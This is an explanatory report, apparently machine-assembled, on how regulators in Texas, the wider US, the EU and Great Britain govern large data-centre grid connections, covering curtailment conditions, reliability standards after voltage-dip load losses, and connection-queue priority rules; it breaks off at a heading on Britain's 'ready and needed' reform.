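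The owner of the power station must notify ERCOT. Once ERCOT has all the information it needs, it has 120 days to study the effect on the grid. The PUCT then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, deny it or impose reasonable conditions. If the PUCT misses the deadline, the arrangement goes ahead. The PUCT's detailed rule for these cases is section 25.205. Only the PUCT, ERCOT, the local utility and the companies in the arrangement can take part in a case, so neighbours and environmental groups have no formal role.

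Docket 59220 showed how much the PUCT could demand. The wind farm company Goodnight Wind and the data centre developer Crusoe applied in January 2026 to put a 260 MW AI data centre behind an existing 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County, in partnership with Google. A 265 MW data centre, Crusoe Load One, already had permission to share the connection. An earlier PUCT order required Crusoe Load One to curtail 265.5 MW within 30 minutes in an emergency.

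ERCOT recommended approving the new site, Crusoe Load Two, if it too could shut down completely within 30 minutes. Together, the two sites would have to be able to cut 525.5 MW of demand, about twice what the wind farm can produce. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes the dispute that followed.

The companies argued that ERCOT was counting the wind farm twice. In their view, the act lets the PUCT make up only for the generation that the grid loses when a data centre connects behind a power station's meter. The grid could never lose more than 265.5 MW from this wind farm, they said, and Load One's duty already covered that amount. They also complained that ERCOT had not considered whether Load One would already be off, or what was happening behind the meter at the time.

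The PUCT rejected this argument on 24 July 2026 because it was concerned with where the wind farm's electricity would go. Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW when an emergency begins.

| Data centres still running | Their combined demand | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 525 MW | Grid supplies 325 MW |
| Load Two only | 260 MW | Grid supplies 60 MW |
| Neither | 0 MW | Grid receives 200 MW |

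Turning off Load One would relieve the grid by 265 MW, so the companies' argument has some force. But Load Two would then use everything the wind farm produced, leaving none for other customers. The PUCT held that the main purpose of the curtailment conditions was to make the generator's whole capacity available to the grid in an emergency. That requires both data centres to stop drawing power. The act also supports the PUCT's position, since it lists reductions in the customer's load as a possible condition and does not limit them to the generator's capacity.

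ERCOT also worried that capping the duty to curtail at the generator's size would encourage developers to pair large loads with small generators. A developer with 1,000 MW of computing and a 50 MW generator, for example, would expose only 50 MW to these early cuts. Utilities could still disconnect the rest during firm load shed, but by then the emergency would be much worse.

Crusoe also argued that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and destroy data. The PUCT treated this as a commercial risk that the companies had accepted in exchange for a faster connection, but it agreed that ERCOT should give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable".

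Load Two will not be paid for these shutdowns, and it cannot join any scheme through which ERCOT or the local utility pays customers to be flexible. The companies objected that this would deprive ERCOT of controllable demand when the grid is under stress. The conditions also bind future owners. Goodnight Wind and the data centre's owner must ask the PUCT to review the conditions between three and five years after the order.

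Wilden (2026) suggests in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the order could become an early template for similar sites. A developer that dislikes the order's terms could instead seek a firm cap on its grid draw through Batch Zero. The order may also encourage developers to buy long-lasting batteries or build sites that never connect to the grid.

During the case, Crusoe transferred Load Two to Ensign Infrastructure, a special-purpose company. White & Case describes this as a way to keep the project's regulatory and financial liabilities off Crusoe's balance sheet. The transfer also means that the customer's name on a grid application may reveal little about who will own or use the computers.

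### The governor's audit

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott wrote to the PUCT and ERCOT, ordering them to audit every data centre in the connection queue and to cover ownership among other subjects. The queue then held more than 1,800 projects of all kinds. Abbott said the audit was necessary because some data centres had not answered an earlier PUCT survey on water and power use, according to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026).

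Each project has to provide information on:

- who owns it and who holds a controlling interest
- its funding, including state and local tax incentives, grants and abatements
- how it will obtain electricity
- how much water it will use over a year and at peak times
- how it will deal with the local community

The ownership question could help officials identify who is behind companies like Ensign. No subject on the list covers what the computers are for or which chips they contain.

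ERCOT responded by postponing the next stage of Batch Zero, which had been due to start on 7 August. The pause also affected sites that had finished their studies and were waiting only for permission to switch on. BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centre demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

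The audit soon became narrower than announced. ERCOT officials told the PUCT in mid-August that it would cover about 250 to 300 projects with roughly 200 gigawatts of demand, as ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports. ERCOT had already planned to check several of these proposals, and Abbott's order changed the timetable and added requirements. By September, ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centres, according to Weber's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026).

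Abbott said that projects that did not meet the requirements of the PUCT, ERCOT and state law must be denied a connection. His letter could not add to those requirements by itself. White & Case concluded that the letter changed no policy and placed no new burdens on data centres, and that the PUCT and ERCOT would continue to decide on individual projects under existing law. ERCOT still planned to ask the PUCT for a "good cause exception" before departing from the Batch Zero timetable.

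Senate Bill 6 provides a legal basis for only part of the audit. The act expressly supports questions about duplicate requests, backup generators, site control and financial commitments. Its connection standards do not mention water, tax breaks, community relations or a project's ultimate owners. If ERCOT refused a connection only because a developer had left the water question blank, the state would need authority from another law or rule. The developer could also cite the utility's duty to serve.

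In practice, the letter had an immediate effect. The governor appoints the PUCT's commissioners, and the PUCT oversees ERCOT, so neither body had much reason to resist. Developers also had little chance of quick relief, because nobody had formally rejected their projects.

ERCOT aimed to complete the audit by December 2026 (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). Texas had also stopped reviewing environmental permits for data centres, but state regulators resumed reviews in November (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Projects affected by the pause still needed clearance from ERCOT.

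### What other states and counties can do

Another state could easily copy parts of Senate Bill 6. Virginia, for example, belongs to PJM, but it regulates the retail service that its data centres buy. It could probably require them to disclose duplicate requests, prove that they control their sites and post security before a utility builds anything for them. It could also make disconnection equipment a condition of retail service.

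Virginia would have more trouble copying the parts of Texas's approach that depend on ERCOT. It cannot tell PJM to study projects in batches or to curtail a data centre before other customers, because those terms belong in PJM's federal tariff. FERC's rulings on co-location in PJM would also complicate any state version of Docket 59220. A governor in a PJM state could still write a letter like Abbott's to the state regulator, but PJM would have no duty to act on it.

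Local governments can avoid this problem by using their power over land. Loudoun County in northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Its board voted in September 2026 to pause new data centre applications, according to DCD, a trade news site. The county did not need authority over electricity to do this, and FERC's jurisdiction over transmission does not give a developer the right to build on a particular plot. Texas counties generally have no zoning powers, so they have fewer ways to stop a project, and the state faces more pressure to act.

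Loudoun's pause applies to new applications, whereas the Texas freeze also covered data centres that companies had already built and were waiting to switch on. Loudoun cannot order a working data centre to reduce its demand. A developer there can still look for land in the next county, but a Texas developer that moved to another county within the ERCOT region would join the same queue.

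## Can US reliability rules bind data centres directly?

Most federal terms for large loads apply to a data centre through its electricity supplier, and state terms apply only within the state. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act gives FERC a more direct route. Congress added it in 2005, two years after a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the US and Canada. It gives FERC jurisdiction over all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the power stations that keep it stable. A data centre that draws 300 MW from that network is a user in the ordinary sense, whether it buys electricity at retail or wholesale.

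In 2006, FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, to draft the reliability standards. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) sets out the process. NERC develops a standard, FERC reviews and approves it, and either can then enforce it. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a specific problem and set a deadline. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

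Section 215 covers city-owned utilities, electric cooperatives and the ERCOT grid, where FERC's power over tariffs is weak or absent. A single standard could therefore apply to data centres in Cleveland, Atlanta and Houston. But a standard must serve the reliable operation of the bulk power system, and neither NERC nor FERC can use one to make anyone build a power station or transmission line.

NERC enforces its standards against companies listed in a registry by function, such as owning generators or operating transmission lines. The registry had no category for data centres, so they were still not subject to NERC's standards, as PJM pointed out in August 2026. NERC spent much of 2026 trying to create a category for them.

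### How one faulty line can disconnect thousands of megawatts

A fault, such as a short circuit or a broken wire, lowers the voltage across the surrounding area. Protective equipment normally isolates the faulty line within a few hundredths of a second, and the voltage recovers. But a data centre's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) detects the dip and immediately switches the computers to batteries or a flywheel. Diesel generators take over if the disturbance lasts.

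The computers keep running, but the site's demand disappears from the grid. Generation suddenly exceeds demand, so the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage also rises, because the lines are carrying less power. The grid can easily absorb the loss of one site, but a cluster of data centres with similar settings may all react to the same dip.

This happened in Virginia at about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, when a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's circuit breakers isolated the fault, then automatically closed again to test whether it had cleared, and each attempt caused another voltage dip. Voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal six times in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres, according to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

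Most battery systems return a site to the grid once the voltage recovers. But some of these data centres had controls that counted voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, a typical setting, the controls kept the site on backup power until staff reconnected it by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

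Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off voltage-support equipment. NERC did not consider either level dangerous, but it was concerned that planners had prepared the grid for the sudden loss of large power stations but not for the sudden loss of this much demand.

A larger incident followed on 22 July 2026, after a conductor came loose on another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary measurements from PJM and the utility Dominion. Load of 2,970 MW switched to backup power, and the resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of its demand, although the two preliminary figures sum to 4,069 MW. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought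 the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the thirty that NERC's standard allows.

Neither incident caused a blackout, so the case for new rules depends on what a bigger one might do. Worryingly, the demand lost more than doubled in two years, and the second wave in 2026 showed that when one group of data centres disconnects, it can cause another to disconnect too. In 2024, the data centres' own controls, not utility equipment, disconnected all of the lost demand. A rule that binds only utilities cannot directly change those controls.

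### The alert of May 2026

NERC first tried to deal with the problem through the companies already on its registry. After a milder alert in 2025, it found that they generally lacked adequate processes for managing the risks of computing loads. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, called NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert set out seven "essential actions" for planners, transmission owners and grid operators:

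1. Collect data for modelling each site, including its UPS settings, how fast its demand can change, and whether it will be used for AI training, inference (running trained models), cryptocurrency mining or conventional computing.
2. Study how much computing load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and what would happen if many sites left at once.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its electrical settings or moves to a significantly different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
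4. Test each site before it enters service, if possible at full load and with the voltage 10% above and below normal.
5. Make sure that ordinary faults do not cut off firm customers, and work with data centres to improve their ability to stay connected.
6. Install recorders that capture how a site behaves during a disturbance.
7. Set up communication with data centres, and issue instructions to them to prevent emergencies.

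The alert was not a reliability standard, so NERC could not penalise a company for failing to take these actions. But recipients had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August.

The alert imposed no duties on data centres. A transmission owner could require the data as a condition of connecting a new site, but it had less leverage over a site that was already running.

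### From voluntary action to mandatory standards

NERC told FERC in March 2026 that it planned to file its first standards for computing loads by the end of the year. On 16 July, FERC ordered NERC to file them by 31 December, saying that the problem needed "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". FERC expected the registration rules by the same date, and a plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027. Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026) point out in *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* that the order placed no immediate requirements on data centres.

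The second Virginia incident came six days later. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, then wrote to the heads of companies in the industry, urging them to pass the proposals on the first ballot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration*. NERC published the drafts on 19 August and allowed 30 days for comments.

The August package also changed who would have to register. Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, compares it with NERC's first proposal.

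| | April 2026 proposal | August 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | One "Computational Load Entity" | Separate owner and operator |
| Minimum size of site | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Minimum connection voltage | 60 kilovolts | 100 kilovolts |
| Computing test | At least 1 MW of computing load | Site "primarily" contains computing equipment |

The new computing test probably excludes a large factory with a 1 MW server room, which the April wording could have covered. An operator could not avoid registration by splitting a data centre's supply between several connections, because the 50 MW threshold applies to the whole site. According to Brinckman, the August criteria would cover about 86% of the 79.5 GW of data-centre load expected by the end of 2027. A 75 MW threshold, like the one in Texas, would cover 80%.

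Separate registrations for owners and operators suit an industry in which one company often owns a building and another runs it. But an AI developer that rents computers in someone else's data centre might be neither. NERC's registry would then list the companies responsible for the site's electrical behaviour, but not the company training a model there.

*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October. They then needed approval from NERC's board and FERC. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). Brinckman had estimated that FERC would approve the package in the first quarter of 2027. Data centres have no duties under the new standards until FERC approves them.

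### What the standards would require

The package has three new standards, CLO-001 to CLO-003. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the August drafts, which would affect a 300 MW data centre in three ways.

Under CLO-001, the owner would give planners the settings that determine when the site disconnects from the grid and how it reconnects. It would also report how much of the site is computing equipment and the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of that equipment. The owner would have to update this information at least every 13 months and document that its computer model of the site matches the equipment in service.

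CLO-002 covers daily operation. The data centre would have to supply the data that grid operators specify, maintain a working line to the local control room, train staff to take spoken instructions and comply with those instructions. Operators can already give orders to many large loads under a tariff or contract, but this duty would carry federal penalties. NERC based CLO-002 partly on TOP-001, an existing standard that excuses a company from instructions that are physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. Data centres will probably get similar exceptions.

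CLO-003 would require recorders that show what happened inside the site and at its grid connection during a disturbance. The owner would also need a process for setting its protective equipment to work properly with the grid's.

None of these duties would limit what a data centre may compute, so a company could face a penalty for giving planners outdated information but not for training a dangerous model. A company would have to tell planners how it expects to use its equipment, because different uses can require different electrical models. "AI training" might be a sufficient description, since NERC's May alert uses that level of detail. As Meier describes them, the drafts would not require information about particular AI models, chips or customers.

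The first standards also set no minimum for ride-through, which is a site's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. A data centre that disconnects during such disturbances would have to tell planners, but it could keep disconnecting. NERC expects to address this in a further standard in 2027. Henry's *Large Load Risk* explains that NERC's working group has recommended starting from the ride-through rule that took effect in Texas on 1 August 2026. The group also wants the drafters to consider separate terms and dates for sites that already operate or have signed connection agreements.

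On 16 November PJM (2026) filed its own proposal with FERC to keep data centres connected during disturbances. If FERC accepts it, ride-through rules could take effect in PJM's region, which had the largest recorded incident, before NERC finishes a national standard.

### The industry's objections

Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer who supports the rules and writes in a personal capacity, gives the most detailed account of their costs in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Savalia explains that data centres switch to batteries early because switching costs almost nothing, whereas losing a rack of servers can be very expensive. Riding through a dip lets the disturbance reach further into the building. Some sites could do this by adjusting their settings, but others would need new vendor software or design changes that take years, and some existing equipment cannot do it.

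Savalia argues that the alternative is worse for data centres. When planners do not know a site's settings, ERCOT's guidance tells them to assume that it disconnects if voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it does not reconnect during the simulation. A site that documents better performance gets a more favourable model. He also argues that grid operators will be reluctant to trust companies offering flexible demand if their data centres keep disconnecting without warning.

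Companies could make these changes voluntarily, but experience with wind and solar farms suggests that many would not. Those farms' electronics also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and Savalia notes that mandatory standards eventually replaced voluntary guidance. NERC counted two data-centre incidents above 1,000 MW in 2025, well after it had published its findings on the first one in Virginia.

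Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, questions whether NERC can draft, ballot and file sound standards within four months. NERC reduced this risk by adapting language from existing standards and leaving the difficult technical limits for later. It also proposed changes to two older standards so that a data centre would not be penalised twice for the same failure. The timetable looks reasonable for rules on data and communication but would have been much riskier for ride-through limits, which some equipment cannot yet meet.

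Developers may also worry that strict rules will slow construction. Alan Cooper, chief executive of the energy company ON.energy, disagrees. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) writes that the first facilities built to the Texas ride-through standard are about to come online. His company has a commercial interest in the issue, and a few new sites cannot show how much it would cost to refit the data centres already clustered in northern Virginia.

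## Who decides on data-centre connections in the European Union?

The company that runs the network decides whether to connect a data centre, on terms that a national regulator sets or approves. EU law limits what both may do, but no EU institution approves or refuses individual connections. The same national regulator normally oversees both the high-voltage network and the local ones, so Europe has no close equivalent of the American dispute over federal and state jurisdiction.

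The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/944* (2019). A directive sets results that each member state must achieve through its own legislation, so procedures differ between countries. This one covers transmission system operators, such as EirGrid in Ireland, and the EU's more than 2,600 distribution system operators, which run the local networks.

The directive also lets every customer freely choose an electricity supplier, and suppliers generally set their own prices. A 300 MW data centre in the EU therefore does not have to buy its electricity from a monopoly, as it would in much of the US, but it still depends on one for its network connection. Public authorities control its supply mainly through access to that network.

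### The right of access and the grounds for refusal

Article 6 of the directive requires network operators to let others use their wires, a rule known as "third-party access". Operators must publish their tariffs, offer them to all customers, and apply them objectively and without discrimination. The regulator must approve the tariffs, or the method of calculating them, before they take effect.

An operator may refuse access where it "lacks the necessary capacity". It must give substantiated reasons, based on objective criteria with a technical and economic justification. The customer can challenge the refusal through a dispute settlement procedure. The regulator must ensure, where appropriate, that the operator explains what work would create enough capacity for the customer. If the nearest substation could supply only 100 MW of our site's 300 MW, the operator could refuse the other 200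 MW, but would have to justify the refusal and identify the missing equipment.

American grid operators have no such clear ground for refusal, and FERC declined to confirm one for PJM. But a European refusal is usually closer to a delay than a permanent rejection, because the directive makes operators responsible for the network's long-term ability to meet reasonable demand.

"Capacity" in Article 6 most naturally means room on the operator's own network. A national shortage of generation is harder to describe as the operator lacking capacity, because network operators do not normally own power stations. This matters in Ireland, where the regulator's conditions for data centres mostly concern generation.

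A developer that cannot get a grid connection may be able to buy power through a "direct line", a private cable between a producer and a customer. Article 7 requires member states to make this possible, but a state may require that grid access be refused first, and may withhold permission if the line would obstruct public service obligations. The companies involved would usually pay for the whole line.

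National regulators must be independent of government and business interests, according to the EU's official summary of the directive on EUR-Lex. A minister who wrote to a regulator, as Governor Abbott wrote to the Texas commission, would therefore have less influence than Abbott did. The regulator could cite its legal independence, and the minister would probably have to change national law to get the same result.

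### Flexible connection agreements

The European Parliament and Council amended the directive in 2024 to help customers connect where the network is full. The new Article 6a requires each country's regulator, or another authority the state chooses, to create a framework for flexible connection agreements. These agreements let an operator limit how much a customer draws from the grid or feeds into it.

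An agreement can specify a firm amount of power that the customer may always draw, and a further amount available only during certain periods of the year. Our 300 MW data centre might get 100 MW at all times and the other 200 MW outside winter evenings. The agreement can also set the network charges for each part and the date when the whole 300 MW should become firm. The customer has to install a certified control system that keeps it within the limits.

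Article 6a is meant to prevent operators from using flexible agreements as an excuse not to expand the network. The agreements should not, as a rule, delay reinforcement, and customers must be able to convert to firm service once the work is complete. An agreement can be permanent only where the authority finds that expansion is not the most efficient solution.

Europe was ahead of the US in offering non-firm service to large customers. By August 2025, ten EU countries had some form of flexible agreement in operation and another five were testing or preparing one, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on efficient and timely grid connections* (2025). Denmark offers large users an indefinite version, which cuts grid fees by more than half and speeds up connection, and a temporary version with a smaller discount.

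The discount can give grid operators a bad incentive. Suppose an operator has to relieve an overloaded line and could either restrict a data centre under its flexible agreement or pay a nearby factory to use less power. Restricting the data centre appears free to the operator, because the data centre has already had its discount, so the operator may choose it even when the factory could cut its demand at a lower total cost. The European Commission warns regulators about this problem, which could leave data centres curtailed more than is efficient.

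### Can regulators change the order of the queue?

At least 16 member states had connection queues in mid-2025. New network equipment takes four to ten years to build, while a new power station or large customer needs only two or three years to connect. Many requests are also speculative. In Slovakia, customers use only about half of the capacity they reserve, and some European queues were 30 times the size of peak demand in 2024.

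Most operators still handle requests in order of arrival, partly because they are unsure what else the law allows. The European Commission says that Article 6 does not require this. A member state or regulator may rank requests differently if its criteria are transparent, objective, non-discriminatory, and technically and economically justified. Network operators should not have sole discretion over the ranking.

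The Commission's main legal support is a March 2025 ruling by the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal held that the Dutch regulator had an independent power to set priorities, as long as it assessed its criteria properly and justified them. The ruling does not settle the question for the whole EU, because only the European Court of Justice can interpret EU law definitively.

The guidance was part of the European Grids Package of December 2025. The package's two legislative proposals dealt with energy infrastructure planning and faster permits (European Hydrogen Observatory, *Grids Package*, 2026). The advice on ranking was not binding, so a regulator could ignore it.

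Where waits for a grid connection are long, the Commission recommends giving priority to projects that relieve congestion and are ready to build. A project that misses its milestones would move to the back of the queue, or lose its place and deposit. Regulators could also consider climate benefits, social value, security, basic needs or economic criteria, but they should not exclude any group of users from the grid. Projects due to connect within one or two years should keep their places.

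Changing the order of the queue would give large data centres only limited help. A 300 MW site usually needs new network equipment, so the order in which the operator builds that equipment matters more than how it shares out existing capacity. France's fast-track process addresses this more directly by guaranteeing firm access within four years to industrial consumers of 400 MW to 1 GW that win a tender and locate in a designated zone near the 400-kilovolt network. Data centres can use the process, but a 300 MW site would be too small.

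### The proposals of 2026

When the Commission published its guidance, it knew of no European country that explicitly ranked connections by their contribution to an economic or policy goal such as the deployment of data centres. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2019/943* (July 2026) would make clear that regulators can do this. When grid capacity is scarce, regulators could use its new Article 18d to deter speculative requests, require projects to be sufficiently advanced and "prioritise categories of system users".

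The proposal lists data centres as one possible category, alongside public services, households, small businesses, heavy industry and transport. It does not rank the categories, so one regulator could put data centres first to attract investment while another puts them behind housing and hospitals. Regulators could also rank data centres against each other, for example by favouring those with flexible demand, batteries or new clean generation on site.

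The Commission says Article 18d clarifies powers that regulators already have. If that is right, regulators need not wait for the new law, though acting before it passes would carry a greater risk of litigation. The evidence that ranking works is thin. Because energy prices had made the proposal urgent, the Commission did not carry out its usual impact assessment. It relied partly on a 2025 consultation in which 71% of respondents at least partly agreed that it would be useful to consider a project's contribution to clean energy or public services.

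The Commission had already proposed special treatment for some data centres in June. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and would support "strategic projects". Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026) reports that projects meeting sustainability criteria would get simpler permits and priority grid connections. The act would identify sustainable sites using the rating scheme under the Energy Efficiency Directive.

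The two proposals could conflict, because the June proposal favours certain data centres throughout the EU, while Article 18d would let each national regulator set the order of priority. If the Dutch regulator put housing first, for example, it might have to decide what "priority" for a strategic data centre meant on a network with no spare capacity.

Neither proposal can take effect until the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on a text. The European Parliament's *Electricity market* file shows that the two have equal status in the procedure for the July proposal. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission has also been developing a model agreement between data-centre operators, energy companies and public authorities for the second half of 2026, and may consider legislation on the subject.

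### Ireland's conditions for data centres

Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) has gone further than the EU guidance by writing connection rules specifically for data centres. It issues these rules as directions to EirGrid and to ESB Networks, which runs the distribution system. The two companies decide on each application.

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, directed the grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said that a moratorium was inappropriate and would contradict government policy, but the law firm William Fry concludes that the direction's criteria were onerous enough to amount to one in practice.

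The CRU replaced that direction on 12 December 2025. The new policy applies to all new applications from data centres, according to Arthur Cox (2025). DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists three criteria for sites with a maximum import capacity above 10 megavolt-amperes, a unit that is close to megawatts for most large sites:

- The data centre's ability to provide new dispatchable generation on site or nearby.
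- New renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the data centre's annual demand.
- The location of the connection, including whether the local grid is constrained.

Dispatchable generation, such as a gas-fired plant, can run when the grid needs it. The generation must also take part in the electricity market. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that new data centres will have to supply homes and businesses as well as themselves. Diesel generators that run only when the site loses power therefore do not seem to meet the condition.

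The two generation criteria deal with different problems. The dispatchable criterion helps when the country may be short of electricity, such as on a windless winter evening. The renewable criterion limits the data centre's effect on national emissions over the year but does not ensure wind or solar power is available in any particular hour.

The renewable criterion would be very demanding for our 300 MW site. At full load, the site would use 2.6 million MWh a year and need about 2.1 million MWh of new renewable output. If Irish wind farms averaged 30% of their maximum output, this would take about 800 MW of new wind capacity. The developer would have to arrange these projects as well as the dispatchable plant and the data centre.

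O’Neill and Loughrey, lawyers at the Irish firm Philip Lee, call the policy a "reset of the bargain" between digital businesses and the grid. It gives developers a clearer route to a connection than they had under the 2021 direction, but only large companies or those with energy partners are likely to be able to use it. Energy Ireland expects the policy to encourage investment in generation, storage and renewable gas (*Ireland’s new Large Energy Users (LEUs) connection policy*, 2026). The policy will take years to affect the power supply because developers have to build the plants first.

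The CRU did not face the jurisdictional obstacle that defeated PJM's plan for new loads to bring their own capacity, because Ireland has no second tier of electricity regulators that could claim the same authority. A legal challenge would more likely concern discrimination, which was FERC's other objection to PJM's plan.

### The Dutch order of priority

Since 2024, the Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), has had a separate, faster queue for connections that serve social or national security purposes, such as schools, hospitals and police stations. After the 2025 tribunal ruling, ACM prepared a new framework to apply from 2026. The table shows the priority groups in its June 2025 draft, as the European Commission describes them, and how they might affect a data centre.

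| Priority group | Examples | Could a data centre qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| "Congestion softeners", which come first | Connections that release capacity for other users | Perhaps, if its batteries or generators relieved the local network |
| National security and essential services | Police, hospitals, water treatment, public transport | Not as an ordinary commercial site |
| Basic needs | Housing | No |

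Requests within each group would still proceed in order of arrival, and projects that missed their milestones would be removed. The draft contains no rule against data centres, but an ordinary commercial data centre would have to wait behind every priority project that needed the same capacity, including any that applied later. On a heavily congested network, this could delay it as much as a moratorium would.

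ACM also tries to recover capacity that customers have reserved but do not need. Since 2023, its policy has required them to prove they will use reserved capacity within two years or risk losing it. This is stricter than the final Texas rule on stalled projects.

A Dutch data centre that cannot get firm service may be able to accept a flexible agreement. Some of these agreements guarantee a minimum level of availability or access in fixed time slots, while others guarantee no access. Companies in the same area can also share a single allocation of grid capacity. Transmission-level agreements that guarantee access 85% of the time are forecast to free up as much as 9 gigawatts, according to the European Commission.

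An 85% guarantee would leave a data centre without assured grid power for up to 1,314 hours a year. A site that trains AI models might be able to pause for some of those hours, but one that serves users around the clock would need another source of electricity. The agreement would suit a developer with a gas plant or very large batteries much better than one with only emergency diesel generators.

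### Germany and Denmark

Germany has made it easier for developers to see where capacity may become available. Its distribution operators publish detailed maps of spare network capacity on a single website, together with their investment plans up to 2045. Germany also uses flexible connection agreements. The maps can help developers avoid congested areas, but they do not determine who should get the remaining capacity when several large customers want it.

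German transmission operators must follow Article 6 when they ration capacity. They may refuse a data centre because the network is full, but they cannot prefer a car factory just because they consider it more valuable. On the Commission's reading, such a preference would need objective criteria and a basis in German law or a regulator's decision.

Denmark planned a larger change for 2026. Its transmission operator, Energinet, announced that it would stop handling requests in order of arrival and instead favour projects that are sufficiently advanced and make the best use of the existing grid, according to Energymagz. The new approach covers large electricity users as well as wind farms, solar farms and batteries. A data centre with land, permits and finance could therefore overtake one that applied earlier but made little progress.

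### Can a rule single out data centres?

Article 6 prohibits discrimination between users but does not require operators to treat them identically. The Commission accepts that regulators may favour certain uses if the criteria are clear, known in advance and open to any user that meets them. A rule that applies only to data centres therefore needs a justification for not covering other large customers.

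Ireland's policy covers only data centres, despite the title "Large Energy Users". If a 300 MW data centre and a 300 MW chip factory both wanted to connect at the same substation, they would place a similar burden on the local network and the national power supply, but only the data centre would have to provide new generation. The energy regulator, the CRU, can argue that data centres as a group add much more new demand than factories. It developed the policy to address rising electricity demand, and the 10 megavolt-ampere threshold exempts small sites that have little effect.

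The location criterion is the easiest part of the policy to defend, because Article 6 allows an operator to consider constraints on the local grid. The requirement for dispatchable generation is more open to challenge, but it is clearly connected to security of supply. The 80% renewable requirement looks weakest under Article 6. A data centre could have ample grid capacity and its own gas plant and still fail this requirement, and the operator could then hardly claim that it lacked the capacity to serve the site.

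A government might instead defend such a condition under Article 9 of the directive, which lets states impose public service obligations on electricity companies for purposes that include security of supply and climate protection. States may set Article 6 aside as far as it would obstruct those obligations, provided this does not affect trade in a way that harms the EU's interests. But the obligations must still be non-discriminatory. The directive's definition of an "electricity undertaking" also excludes final customers, so a state would probably have to place the obligation on the network operator rather than the data centre.

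Article 18d would strengthen the CRU's position if it became law, because it names data centres as a category and allows regulators to consider environmental benefits. But it would only let regulators "prioritise" users, which fits putting data centres last when capacity is scarce fairly well, but not refusing them where capacity is available. An outright ban on new data-centre connections would be harder still to defend, since the Commission warns in its guidance against excluding any group of users from the grid.

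The Dutch approach carries less legal risk because it names the users that should go first and leaves data centres in the general queue with other businesses. A developer would have to argue that hospitals, housing or projects that relieve congestion did not deserve priority. That case would be much harder to win than one against giving priority to a chip factory with the same demand as the data centre.

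## Who decides on data-centre connections in Great Britain?

As in most EU countries, a single regulator, Ofgem, oversees both the high-voltage and local electricity networks in Great Britain. But British ministers have more direct power over the connection queue than their counterparts in Washington or Brussels. Since December 2025, the energy secretary has been able to rewrite the connection rules and change the order in which customers connect.

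The table draws on the UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026), a consultation on data centres and other large users. The rules it describes apply in England, Scotland and Wales.

| Body | Main powers over a data centre's connection |
|---|---|
| Energy secretary | Sets policy; can temporarily change licences, industry codes and connection agreements |
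| Ofgem | Grants and enforces network companies' licences; approves or rejects changes to industry codes; shares the temporary powers |
| National Energy System Operator (NESO) | Runs the transmission queue and issues connection offers with the network owners |
| Transmission owners | Assess, design and build high-voltage connections |
| Distribution network operators | Connect customers to the local networks they own |

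The industry codes, a contract among the companies that run and use the network, set the terms of access. Those companies normally propose changes to the codes, and a major change can take years. Ofgem can approve or reject a proposal, but it can start one itself only through a formal review. The new ministerial powers bypass this process.

### From first come, first served to "ready and needed"

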